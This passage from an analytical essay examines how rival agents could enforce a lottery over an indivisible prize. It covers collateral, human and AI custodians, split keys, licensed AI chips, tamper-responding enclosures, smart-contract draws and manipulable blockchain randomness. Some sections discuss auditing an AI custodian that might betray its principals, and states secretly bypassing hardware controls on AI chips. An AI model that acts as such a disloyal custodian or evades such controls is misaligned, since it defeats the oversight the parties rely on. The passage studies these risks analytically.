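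Storing equal numbers of weapons was also a very unequal sacrifice. The Nepal Army had more than 90,000 soldiers and kept most of its weapons, while the Maoists locked up most of what they declared. The stronger side therefore gave up a much smaller share of its strength, which is the reverse of what the collateral calculation recommends.

The arrangement nevertheless survived a serious political defeat for the Maoists. They won the most seats in the 2008 election and led the government, but left office in May 2009 after the president blocked Prachanda's attempt to dismiss the head of the army. They still held the keys and did not go back to war. The UN mission closed in January 2011 with the weapons still in storage. The Maoists handed the keys to a multi-party committee that September, and the army took over the camps in April 2012.

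The containers were only part of the reason the arrangement held. A party that loses office can hope to win it back, and a Maoist was prime minister again by the time the party gave up the keys. This means k in the compliance condition was well above zero. The loser of a lottery over an indivisible prize would have no such hope, so the same loose arrangement might not restrain it.

### Iran's uranium and the Tehran Declaration

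The Tehran Declaration proposed a deposit of uranium that never took place. Iran needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and other countries feared that it might turn its low-enriched uranium into material for a bomb. On 17 May 2010, Iran, Turkey and Brazil announced that Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of the uranium to Turkey and, in return, receive 120 kilograms of reactor fuel within a year. The Vienna Group, made up of the United States, Russia, France and the International Atomic Energy Agency, would first have to accept the plan.

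The uranium would remain Iran's property while it was in Turkey, and both Iran and the Agency could station observers there. This addressed Iran's fear that it would hand over its uranium and never receive the fuel. In a letter to Brazil's president a month earlier, Barack Obama had described a similar plan as holding the uranium in escrow.

Uranium meets most of the requirements for a deposit. Inspectors can weigh it, it keeps its value for years, and Iran couldn't enrich it further while it was in another country. The release conditions were weaker. Turkey was to return the uranium quickly and unconditionally at Iran's request if the other parties broke the terms, but the declaration did not name anyone to decide whether they had. Iran might therefore have been able to recover the deposit just by accusing them of breaking the terms.

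The deposit was also too small by the time Iran agreed to it. The 1,200 kilograms was about three-quarters of Iran's known stock when the Vienna Group's members first discussed the amount in October 2009, but only about half by May 2010. The rest would have been roughly enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further. Iran was producing more than 100 kilograms a month, so it could have replaced the whole deposit within about a year. It had also begun enriching some uranium to nearly 20%, a large step towards weapons grade, and the declaration did not require it to stop.

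The day after the declaration, the United States announced that the major powers had agreed on a draft sanctions resolution. On 9 June, the United States, France and Russia sent the Agency their objections to the plan. The Security Council adopted the sanctions the same day, with Brazil and Turkey voting against them, and Iran kept its uranium.

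## Who holds the deposit and what stops the holder from keeping it

A custodian has to be strong enough to keep the deposit from the loser of the draw, but the same strength would also help it steal the deposit, so it must be unable or unwilling to do that. Forethought describes the same difficulty for a world police force, where an enforcer strong enough to be credible becomes the biggest prize to capture or influence.

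### When a custodian stays honest

Let V be the value of the deposit to the custodian, s the chance that the custodian would get away with keeping it, and R what the custodian would lose in reputation and future fees by trying. The custodian expects no gain from trying to keep the deposit when R ≥ sV.

In the running example, A puts up collateral of 0.42 and B puts up 0.28. If the custodian also holds the prize, worth 1, it holds 1.70 in total. Suppose it handles ten deposits of this size a year and charges 1% for each. It earns 0.17 a year, and at a discount rate of 10% its future fees are worth 1.70 today. The threat of losing those fees is just enough to deter theft, even if the custodian were certain to escape any other penalty. If someone then brings it a deposit ten times as large, those fees are worth only a tenth of what it could steal.

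Weapons make the problem worse because they add to the custodian's own strength. Suppose A has 60 units of force, B has 40 and the custodian has 10, and each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the forces involved. The table shows the custodian's chances as A and B hand over more of their forces:

| Share deposited | Against B alone | Against A and B together | Against B, if it can't use the deposit | Against both, if it can't use the deposit |
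|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 9% | 20% | 9% |
| Half | 75% | 55% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% | 71% | 50% |

Once the custodian controls half the forces, it would probably defeat both owners combined. Locks that stop it from using the weapons reduce this danger. The custodian doesn't have to beat B alone, because A wants its prize and can help. With half the forces locked away, B would have a 33% chance against A and the custodian combined. If the custodian sided with B instead, A's chance would be only 50%.

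The parties can tolerate some risk of theft. If the custodian keeps everything with probability e, the lottery is worth 0.40(1 − e) − 0.28e to B. B prefers this to war, which is worth 0.28, as long as e is below about 18%, and A's limit is the same. But if the custodian could also use the deposit to take other property worth 2 from each side, B's limit would drop to about 4.5%.

One response is to divide control so that nobody can act alone. Under two-of-two control, A and B must both consent to a release. Under two-of-three control, an arbiter has a third key, and any two keys are enough. The main designs compare as follows:

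| Design | Who can seize the deposit | Who can block its release | Who can destroy it | If a party disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside custodian | The custodian | The custodian | The custodian | If the custodian leaves, the loser may get to the deposit first |
| Two-of-two keys | Neither side alone | Either side | Either side, by deleting its key | Nobody can ever release it |
| Two-of-three keys | Any two together | Any two together | Any two, by deleting their keys | The remaining two can release it |
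| Weights encrypted under a split key | Enough key-holders together | Enough holders refusing | The same holders, if no other copy exists | The rest can proceed if they still have enough shares |
| Chips needing licences from both sides | Neither side can run them alone | Either side | Either side can disable them | They stop when the last licence expires |
| AI custodian | The AI, or whoever controls it | The same | The same | It may continue if its machines keep running |
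| Self-destroying device | Nobody, if the device works | Whoever controls the release | Anyone who can tamper with it | It stays sealed unless it has a timed release |

### Outside guarantors in civil wars

Civil wars provide the most systematic evidence on human custodians. A settlement usually requires both armies to disband, and afterwards neither side can punish the other for breaking the settlement. An outside power can do much of a custodian's job by promising to protect both sides during this period, even if it never holds the weapons.

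*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) covers 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Outside powers guaranteed settlements in six of them, and all six settlements lasted the five years Walter required to count them as successful. Of the 35 wars without a guarantee, only two ended in a successful settlement, in Colombia and Yemen, where neither side had an organized partisan army to disband.

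To check whether guarantors had picked wars that were about to end anyway, Walter looked separately at the 17 wars in which the two sides had negotiated. All six with guarantees ended in settlement, compared with two of the other eleven. She also looked for signs that the parties themselves had cared about guarantees. Robert Mugabe, for example, called it vital that Britain had stationed Commonwealth troops with his fighters in what became Zimbabwe.

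These checks don't rule out selection, since outside powers can also choose among negotiations. Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017) noted that nobody had yet systematically studied how guarantees come about. Six cases are also very few, and one is doubtful. Syria sent 30,000 troops to Lebanon in 1976, and Walter counts the settlement as a success. But historians usually date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, and Syrian troops stayed until 2005.

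Syria met all three of Walter's conditions for a credible guarantor. It had its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish either side, and troops on the ground to show its resolve. The first two conditions also give a custodian the motive and the means to stay. But a guarantor that leaves early is of little use. In Laos and Vietnam, fighting resumed soon after the outside forces withdrew.

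Most of the guarantees were much weaker than Syria's. Walter found that agreements needed less outside force when they left each side some protection of its own. In Zimbabwe, the Commonwealth force had only 1,200 soldiers, but many guerrillas gathered near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, where they could escape an attack, and white settlers could keep British citizenship.

*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. The Nicaraguan settlement of 1989 gives this doubt some support, because its guarantors sent only 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers. But Walter's *Committing to Peace*, which used data up to 1992, still found that civil wars rarely end in settlement without active outside intervention.

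Her 1997 data also bear on indivisible stakes. Four of the 23 wars in which dividing the country seemed impossible ended in settlement, as did two of the ten in which division seemed easy. This fits Powell's view that the real obstacle to settlement is commitment. But under these settlements the two sides mostly shared power. The loser of a lottery gets nothing, so restraining it would probably take a stronger custodian.

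### Two keys and the loser's veto

A and B don't need an outsider if they split a secret key between them. *PriFFT* (2025), a system for fine-tuning language models on private data, uses a simple method for splitting secrets. One party gives the other a random number and keeps the difference between that number and the secret. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret, and one party can restore it only if the other sends its share.

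If such a key controls the prize, the loser can veto the release. Suppose A wins, but B refuses to send its share of the key. The prize is worth 1 to A, and B has nothing to lose by waiting, so if they bargain on equal terms, A will pay 0.5 for B's consent. If B had won, it would have paid A the same amount. Each side ends up with 0.5 whoever wins the draw.

Locking B's collateral under the same keys as A's larger deposit gives B something to lose, but it also lets B block the deposit's release. On equal terms, the payment rises to 0.57. The two sides could instead consent before the draw by signing one release for each possible result, but then some person or program must ensure that only the release matching the actual result takes effect.

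### Adding arbiters

With two-of-three control, any two of the winner, the loser and the arbiter can release the prize, so the winner doesn't need the loser's consent. The arbiter can't take the money alone, but it can collude with either side. If B loses an honest draw, it gets back only its own 0.28. With the arbiter's help it could take all 1.70, so it could offer a bribe of up to 1.42. If the arbiter would lose a reputation worth 0.70 by cheating, a bribe of 0.80 leaves both of them better off. If the arbiter disappears, the winner needs the loser's consent again, and the loser can block the release.

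More arbiters make collusion harder, but no threshold solves every problem. Suppose that the loser has a 10% chance of being able to bribe each arbiter, independently of the others:

| Keys required | Chance that the loser can seize the prize | Chance that the loser can block its release |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three, with one arbiter | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five, with three arbiters | 2.8% | 2.8% |
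| Four of five, with three arbiters | 0.1% | 27.1% |

If three of the five keys are enough to release the prize, the three arbiters could also take it for themselves. Requiring a fourth key prevents this, but then the loser can block the release by bribing one arbiter. If all three arbiters depend on the same government or run on the same AI model, whatever corrupts one may also corrupt the others.

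*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) finds similar trade-offs in proposals for states to control AI chips jointly. If every state must approve each renewal of the chips' software, any one of them can threaten to block it unless the others meet its demands. If approval from two of three states is enough, two can still refuse together and make demands of the third.

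### Splitting a key to model weights

The usual way to set such thresholds is a scheme Adi Shamir published in 1979, which splits a secret into n shares. As *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) explains, any t of the shares reconstruct the secret, while t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. A two-of-three scheme can be pictured as a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. Each party gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with any secret. The real scheme uses arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, and higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. *NOMAI* (2026) applies the scheme to joint training with private model weights.

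An owner could encrypt a model's weights and split only the key, which is much shorter, among several holders. This protects the weights until enough holders combine their shares. After that, whoever has the key can copy the weights and use them without asking the holders again. Splitting the key also doesn't stop the owner from using an unencrypted copy they kept.

Threshold decryption works without anyone assembling the full key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which several sites built a joint encryption key, but each kept its own secret share of the decryption key. The sites computed on encrypted data, and every site had to help decrypt each aggregate result. The fitted coefficients differed from those of an unencrypted calculation by less than two trillionths. But this was a small statistical model, and any site could have stopped the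 work by refusing to take part.

Large AI models need far more computation. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says that even cryptographic proofs about how developers use AI chips currently require too much computation, and recommends building the checks into the hardware.

### Chips that need permission to run

Chips allow another kind of joint custody, in which the owner keeps the hardware but others decide whether it can run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each AI chip. Each block checks for a signed, up-to-date licence and stops an essential part of the chip if it finds none. The blocks generate random numbers that each licence must match, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The paper suggests that such hardware could require approval from several parties.

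If the chips need licences from both A and B, the loser can switch off the winner's chips by withholding its licence. Aarne and Petrie instead describe chips that need a licence from only one of several states, so the states can disable a chip only if they all agree. That protects each state from the others, but it would also let the loser of a lottery keep its own chips running. The two agents would need chips that require both signatures before the draw and only the winner's afterwards, and a trustworthy way to send the result to the chips.

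The length of the licence also matters. With three-month licences, an example Aarne and Petrie use for software updates, a loser that renewed just before the draw would have almost three months to fight. Shorter licences reduce this time, but a broken connection or a missing signatory then disables the chips sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests limiting the amount of computation instead of time, but a loser could save up its allowance and use it all on an attack.

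Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that secretly learns to bypass the controls on its own chips, because it could then refuse to renew everyone else's. In their simple model of an AI race, cooperating is worth 1 and winning is worth 1.5. If the first state to defect has a 75% chance of winning, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 1.01, which is roughly the same as cooperating. If a secret bypass raised the chance of winning to 90%, defecting would be worth about 1.22. This is one reason they think an agreement that only verifies how states use chips may be more stable than one that locks the chips. If a state defects from a verification-only agreement, the other side can respond at once.

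By 2026, only the simpler parts of such a system existed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud providers can already cut off customers, but it describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have shown that Nvidia's H100 chips can help prove their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, and the delay before the chip's signed reply limits how far away it can be. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill to require location checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Location checks don't give several parties control over a chip.

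Many AI chips can already sign messages, but it is unclear how well they would resist a determined attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that secure signing would take one to three years and tamper-evident chips one to five. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes combining a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that enforces rules, says several technical problems remain. Chips that rival parties jointly authorize would need all these components, so they are still only a proposal.

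### Deposits that destroy themselves

A custodian can't profit from a deposit that becomes useless when anyone tries to take it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of enclosure for AI chips. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has broken in, which is enough if the other side can respond later. A tamper-responding one permanently disables the chip before the intruder can extract its keys or bypass its rules.

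Anyone who can reach the device can destroy the deposit. A loser could threaten to break the seal unless the winner paid, much as it could threaten to withhold a key. An accident could also destroy the deposit. If the device held the prize and all the collateral, A and B should accept it only if the chance of such an accident was below about 18%, the same limit as for the chance that a custodian steals everything.

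Rivals may also suspect each other of building a secret way into the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each from a different group of countries, and passing everything through two security processors that must agree. Neither group could then open the device through a weakness in its own part. But if the processors disagree, the device locks, so either group could stop it from working.

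This protects computing power better than it protects model weights. An attacker has to compromise many chips to gain much computing power, but may need only one compromised device to leak a model. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspecting one device in every thousand would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but a 0.1% chance of catching a lone compromised device.

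### An AI system as custodian

An AI system might avoid the custodian's problem by having no use for the deposit. If its builders could give it fixed rules and no desire for power, V would be close to zero and the system's strength would be less of a threat. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly building a military force, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to deter either country from breaking a deal. Because both countries would help design the systems' motives, those motives could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

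States keep weapons partly because nobody can hold their rivals to a promise. The American states gave up military power to a federal government, but rival great powers have never had an institution they trusted that much. An AI system might follow the same rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. It might not need superhuman intelligence, as long as it could hold the weapons, the parties trusted it enough, and the deal was better than the alternatives. Leaders who already relied on AI to run their armies and economies might find handing weapons to an AI less strange than it sounds now.

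The parties would still have to check the custodian's motives, which could be as hard as checking each other's, and every method of checking would itself need to be checked. If the custodian could take other property worth 2 from each side, B could tolerate only about a 4.5% risk of betrayal. If B initially puts that risk at 10% and audits the custodian with a tool that has a 58% chance of exposing a bad one, the best rate that Sheshadri and colleagues measured, a clean result lowers B's estimate to about 4.5%, which is barely low enough.

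Whoever controls the machines that run the custodian might be able to alter it or switch it off. Giving both sides joint control brings back the earlier difficulties. For example, if either side can stop the system, the loser can stop it after the draw.

One side may gain a decisive advantage before the parties can build such a system and learn to trust it. Higher stakes give the parties more reason to negotiate, but also more reason to attack first if they fear losing. Governments might also forbid their AI systems from bargaining. Even if the custodian worked as intended, it would enforce a deal that reflected who held power when the parties made it. The leaders of the major powers could divide the world's resources among themselves, and the custodian would hold everyone else to that division.

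## How a smart contract holds the stakes and pays the winner

A smart contract can replace a custodian when the deposit exists as an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Participants called validators add new transactions in batches called blocks, and the other computers reject any block that breaks the rules. Bitcoin's ledger mainly records payments, while a transaction on Ethereum can also send a command to a smart contract. The contract pays out only as its code provides, so a party can't take back its deposit just because it has changed its mind.

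### The steps of a two-party lottery

Miller and Bentov (2016), in *Zero-Collateral Lotteries in Bitcoin and Ethereum*, give the code of a short contract that draws between two players at even odds. Kniep and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Tyche*, explain how to weight the odds, so A and B could use such a contract for a 60:40 draw. It has five steps:

1. A and B transfer their stakes to the contract. If one of them fails to pay by a deadline, the other can withdraw its stake.
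2. Each side picks a long random number and posts a hash of it. The hash commits that side to the number without revealing it.
3. Each side opens its commitment by posting the number itself. The contract hashes the number again and rejects it if the two hashes differ.
4. The contract combines the numbers into a fraction between 0 and 1. A wins if the fraction is below 0.6, and otherwise B wins.
5. After a final deadline, either side can trigger the payment, which sends everything to the winner.

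A side that misses the deadline in step 2 or step 3 loses automatically.

The contract combines the numbers by comparing them digit by digit in binary, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. With four-digit numbers, A's 1101 and B's 1001 give 0100, which is 4. Dividing by the 16 possible values gives 0.25, so A wins. As in the joint lottery that Kalai and colleagues describe, the result is random if either side's number is random.

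Miller and Bentov point out two ways to cheat. If the numbers are short, a player can hash every possible number until it finds the one that matches its opponent's commitment. A player can also copy its opponent's hash. If A copied B's hash, waited for B to open and then posted the same number, every digit would agree, the fraction would be 0 and A would win every time. The contract prevents copying by making each player hash its number together with its own public key, which identifies it on the chain.

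The fees were low even in 2016, when a two-player lottery on Ethereum would have cost about 22 cents by Miller and Bentov's formula.

### Refusing to open a commitment

One side has to open its commitment first. Suppose A does, and B works out that A has won. If the contract cancels the draw and returns the stakes whenever a number is missing, B can withhold its number and go to war, which is worth 0.28 to it, instead of conceding and getting nothing. B will still open its commitment whenever it has won, so it expects 0.568 rather than 0.40. It would expect the same in a lottery without a contract if it only pretended to rewrite itself. If A opens last, it can do the same to B. Both would rather wait, so perhaps neither will open.

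Holding a new draw after each refusal doesn't help. If B can refuse once and draw again, its chance of winning rises from 40% to 64%, and with two refusals it reaches about 78%.

Better cryptography can't remove this advantage completely. Kniep and Wattenhofer cite Richard Cleve's theorem that a cheat can shift the odds by at least on the order of 1/r in any coin-tossing protocol with r rounds of messages. The way around the theorem is to ensure that a refusal can only shift the odds against the side that refuses. Fournier (2019), in *scriptless lotteries on bitcoin from oblivious transfer*, credits Iddo Bentov with the idea of using collateral to make both sides open, and Adam Back with the idea of making a silent player lose by default.

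The collateral needed depends on what follows a refusal:

| After a refusal | Forfeit that deters B | Forfeit that deters A |
|---|---|---|
| The sides go to war | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| The contract holds a new draw | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The other side gets the prize | None | None |

In the second case, the same forfeits are enough even if a side can refuse again and again, provided that it pays each time.

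A forfeit that deters B may still be too small to compensate A. When A wins the draw, it should receive a prize worth 1. If B refuses to open and they go to war, A expects 0.42, so it would need another 0.58 to be no worse off. Collateral of 0.28 protects A if B calculates correctly, but not if B refuses by mistake or out of spite.

Loss by default solves both problems, because the contract already holds the prize and can give it to A without B's number. If B has lost the draw, it gets nothing whether or not it reveals its number. But if B's connection fails, or validators leave out its message, B loses a draw it might have won. As with a rigged draw, B should still prefer the lottery to war if the chance of such a failure is below 30%. But A has a reason to cause one, since it would raise A's chance of winning from 60% to 100%. A longer deadline makes this harder but slows the draw.

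### Three designs and their deposits

*Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) describes a lottery that uses timed commitments, in which a player must reveal its secret by a deadline or pay a fine from its deposit. The fine has to compensate every other player in full, because the lottery is meant to protect an honest player however irrationally the others behave. If N players each bet 1 coin, the pot is N coins, and a player that refuses to reveal its secret must pay that amount to each of the other N − 1 players. Each player therefore has to deposit N(N − 1) coins on top of its bet, which is 2 coins with two players and 56 with eight. In return, the lottery is quick, because all the players commit together and then reveal together, so the number of rounds stays the same however many take part.

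Miller and Bentov got rid of the deposit by combining loss by default with a knockout tournament. The players meet in pairs, and each winner goes on to the next match. If a player refuses to open, its opponent advances, so nobody needs compensation. A tournament of N players has log₂ N levels of matches, so eight players need three.

On Ethereum, each match has its own contract, which looks up the winners of the two matches before it. Bitcoin's simpler scripting language can't do this, so all the players must sign transactions in advance for every way the tournament could go. A match can end in three ways. The first player may miss its deadline and lose. If it opens, the second player either opens and wins or stays silent and loses. The two earlier matches can therefore end in nine combinations, and the next match needs a set of signed transactions for each. The total number of transactions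 grows exponentially with the number of players.

In the Bitcoin lottery, both players sign a release for each possible result before either knows who has won. The numbers they reveal complete one of these releases, and the network won't let anyone spend the same coins again through another. Signing in advance is manageable with only two players, and it addresses a weakness of two-key escrow, where the loser can demand payment for its signature after the draw.

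Bartoletti and Zunino (2016) independently designed a similar tournament in *Constant-deposit multiparty lotteries on Bitcoin*. Each player's deposit can be zero and doesn't depend on the number of players. The players also sign far fewer transactions beforehand, but Bitcoin would have to change how it checks signatures. The looser check lets a cheat use a forged transaction to shut an honest player out of a match. That player can then collect what it has won so far, so on average it loses nothing. If the deposit is above zero, the cheat can expect to lose money by interfering. Miller and Bentov nevertheless class the payouts as non-ideal, since an honest player may not get its full chance at the pot. This objection is serious when the prize is indivisible, such as a site, because a player who is shut out can't collect part of it.

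| Design | Deposit on top of a bet of 1 | Rounds | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | 2 with two players, 56 with eight | The same for any number of players | Bitcoin, with unusual transactions that few miners then processed |
| Miller and Bentov | None | Grows with the logarithm of N | Ethereum, or Bitcoin with an upgrade called SegWit and exponentially many signatures |
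| Bartoletti and Zunino | Any fixed amount, including zero | Grows with the logarithm of N | A change to Bitcoin's signature rules |

All three designs also assume that an honest player's transactions reach the chain in time and that nobody can later reverse them. To guard against reversal, Miller and Bentov suggest waiting for six new blocks after each stage. A two-player draw on Bitcoin then takes 12 blocks, or about two hours.

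For A and B, loss by default is clearly better than a deposit, because they can use the money saved as collateral against a fight. The tournament matters only if there are more than two claimants. Suppose a third agent, C, joins them, and they agree on chances of 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. In Kniep and Wattenhofer's weighted version, B and C could meet first at 60:40. The winner takes over their combined weight and meets A at even odds, so B's overall chance is 30% and C's is 20%.

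### What the loser can still do

Once the contract has paid A, B's cooperation no longer matters. B gave up control of the prize before the draw, and A doesn't need B's signature to receive it. This is close to the commitment devices in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which carry out the result at the moment of the draw.

B may still be able to defeat A in a war, but that wouldn't change an entry on the chain. B would also need the secret key that A uses to sign transactions. If B has a 40% chance of winning and a 25% chance of then getting the key, fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.07 to it instead of 0.28. Collateral of 0.07 in the same contract is enough to make B concede. These figures assume that the code has no flaws and that the chain's users don't override it.

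Whoever holds the prize has to deposit it first, which may be the hardest step to agree on. The contract reduces the risk by letting the owner recover the prize if the other side doesn't join by the deadline. Suitable prizes include a unique digital token, or the sole right to administer another contract that manages other people's money. Two agents could easily fight over that right, which is as indivisible as a holy site.

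### Contracts as commitment devices for AI agents

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes unilateral commitment devices, which one agent can use alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several agents. A lottery contract is multilateral. It binds A and B only once both have joined, so it avoids the situation where B has rewritten itself and A hasn't.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Crapis et al., 2023) makes the general case for such contracts. Much research on cooperation between AI systems assumes that agents can credibly commit to running a particular program, without explaining what would enforce the commitment. Blockchains offer commitment devices that are already in use and can coordinate algorithmic agents even when opponents could gain millions or billions of dollars by cheating.

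Sun and colleagues note that existing commitment devices can leak private information and that users or mediators may manipulate them. Their examples come from maximal extractable value, the profit someone can make by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. They ask whether AI agents that cooperate under perfect commitment would still cooperate when the devices have these flaws, and they call for experiments to find out.

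The best-known experiments with learning agents assume perfect enforcement. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, to train agents in games where selfish behaviour leaves everyone worse off. Before playing, the agents can agree to a contract that transfers reward between them under set conditions. With such contracts available, they learned to act in ways that were better for the group. The experiments show that selfish agents can learn to accept useful contracts, but they don't test whether an agent could escape one, because the simulation carried out every transfer.

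The same idea would work for the rewriting game between A and B. Each gains 0.168 by leaving itself unchanged, whatever the other does. If a contract made an agent that hadn't rewritten itself pay slightly more than 0.168 to one that had, rewriting would become the better choice for both. In a simulation, the program running the game can check which agents have rewritten themselves and make the transfer. A contract on a blockchain would have to get this information from an outside source.

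### Prizes outside the chain

A contract's code can use only the information that reaches the chain. If the prize is a site, the contract can transfer a token that names A as the owner, but it can't detect whether B has left or make B leave. B is then in much the same position as the loser of an ordinary lottery, except that the contract may hold some of B's collateral. The contract needs a report of whether B has left before it can release or forfeit that collateral, and a service that supplies such reports is called an oracle.

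Errors in the oracle's reports increase the collateral needed. If the oracle detects 90% of defections but also accuses 5% of losers that comply, defecting raises B's chance of losing its collateral by only 85 percentage points. Deterring B therefore requires collateral of 0.28/0.85, or about 0.33, instead of 0.28. For A, the amount rises from 0.42 to about 0.49. If the oracle accused half of all losers regardless of what they did, no amount of collateral would work.

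The contract also needs a rule for what to do if the oracle's report never arrives. If it returns the collateral, a loser that intends to fight will try to block the report. If it pays the collateral to the winner, the winner has a reason to block a report that would confirm the loser's compliance. Loss by default works well when a player doesn't post its number, because each player is responsible for posting its own. But a missing report may be neither player's fault, or the fault of the player that benefits.

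A contract on a public chain can't hold a secret, such as a password or a set of model weights, and give it only to the winner, because anyone can read what the contract stores. The agents could put an encrypted copy on the chain, but a person or device would have to keep the key until after the draw, so the agents would again need a custodian.

Computing hardware might be easier to transfer. If AI chips ran only with a licence from the owner named on the blockchain, the contract's payment would itself move control of the computing power from B to A, though such chips have only been proposed.

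*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a smart contract as agreement, escrow agent and court in one. In its example, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in a contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays. This works because the proof can go on the chain, but no similar proof exists for the surrender of a building. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly states that a chain can enforce payment once set conditions hold, but that people or other systems still have to assess how well a task was done and settle who is legally responsible.

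### How AI agents used escrow in 2025 and 2026

AI agents already use contracts of this kind, mostly to buy things. According to *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify introduced an escrow contract for online purchases in 2025. It holds the buyer's money, and if the seller hasn't collected it by a deadline, the buyer can take it back without the seller's consent. Developers have since connected this escrow to x402, a standard that lets software pay for data or computing over the web without an ordinary customer account. The organizations behind x402 report hundreds of millions of payments.

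*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a direct form of x402 payment, in which the agent receives its money at once, and an escrow form, which uses the Agent Commerce Protocol. In the escrow form, the client pays into a contract, which later deducts fees and sends the rest to the provider. Every job on the protocol uses the same contract, so a single flaw in it could put all the deposits at risk.

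ERC-8183, a specification for escrow on Ethereum, adds an evaluator to judge the work. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains that a client deposits the payment, a provider does the job, and the evaluator decides whether the contract pays the provider or refunds the client. The evaluator, which can be an AI agent, has the same role as the oracle in a lottery over a physical site. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, warns that a compromised evaluator could approve fraudulent work or reject good work. It suggests making evaluators post collateral, choosing panels of them at random, and watching for unusual patterns of approval.

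These safeguards suit a market with many small jobs better than a lottery over a valuable site, because the lottery happens once and there is no pattern of similar decisions to check.

Reputation is also a weak restraint on the agents themselves. *Tempting the Agent* notes that a good reputation attracts larger jobs, which makes it more valuable to keep but also more tempting to exploit. The underlying systems let anyone join and don't necessarily tie an agent's identity to a real person or company, so an agent that defected after a draw might return under a new name. A should therefore count only B's locked collateral towards f, not B's reputation.

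Agents have also begun to propose their own escrow systems. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reproduces a post from February 2026 about what happens when one agent pays another and gets nothing in return. The agent that wrote it claimed to have built an escrow contract, a network of arbitrators who put up collateral, and a program that limits how much an agent can spend. It called this the "first complete legal system for autonomous AI agents". Agents on the network also make fanciful claims (another had proclaimed itself king a week earlier), so the post is poor evidence that the software works.

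## How the random draw on a blockchain can be manipulated

A smart contract can't generate a random value itself, because thousands of computers repeat each of its calculations and must all get the same answer. It can't keep a secret seed either, because anyone can read what it stores. Somebody outside the contract has to supply the random value, and may learn it before everyone else does.

In the two-party lottery described above, A and B supply the random numbers themselves. Contracts with many players usually take a ready-made value instead, because collecting a number from every player is slow. A and B might do the same to avoid losing by default if a message arrives late. The fairness of the draw then depends on who sees the value first and what it would cost them to discard or delay it.

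### Block hashes and timestamps

The simplest sources of randomness are the facts that the chain records about each block. According to the security company LevelBlue, those that contracts commonly use include the block's number, timestamp and hash, and the address of the miner that produced it. Miners produce blocks on chains such as Bitcoin by competing to solve a computational puzzle. Ethereum had miners until 2022, when it replaced them with validators, who put up money as a stake and take turns producing blocks.

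Some of these facts aren't random at all. Anyone can predict a block's number and, on Ethereum today, can also predict its timestamp, because blocks appear only at fixed 12-second intervals. Other facts are hard to predict, but an attacker can read them before placing a bet. Dedaub's *Bad Randomness is Even Dicier Than You Think* points out that the attacker need not be a miner. All transactions in a block can read the same values, so an attacker's program can compute a contract's "random" number just before the contract does, and bet only when it will win.

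A contract can instead use the hash of a future block, which nobody knows when the players bet. The miner that finds the block learns its hash first, and if that hash makes the miner lose, the miner can throw the block away and hope for a better one, giving up the block's reward. Hacking Distributed's *How not to run a blockchain lottery* (2017) describes a scheme that combined the hashes of two blocks, the second five places after the first. Adding the second block didn't help, because its miner already knew the first hash and so had full control of the result.

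Block hashes are even less suitable on Ethereum today. The validator that proposes a block can change the block's hash at almost no cost by reordering the transactions, and can calculate the new hash in a fraction of a second. In a draw with even odds, a validator that tries ten versions of the block has a 99.9% chance of finding one that wins.

In *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, Ferreira (2026) combines a future block hash with secret numbers from the players, and claims that this makes manipulation infeasible even if all the players collude. Whether that holds depends on when the players reveal their numbers. If they do so before the block appears, its proposer knows every other input to the draw and can look for a hash that gives a favourable result. If they do so afterwards, the last player can work out the result before revealing and can refuse to reveal,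 unless the contract imposes a forfeit.

### How RANDAO works

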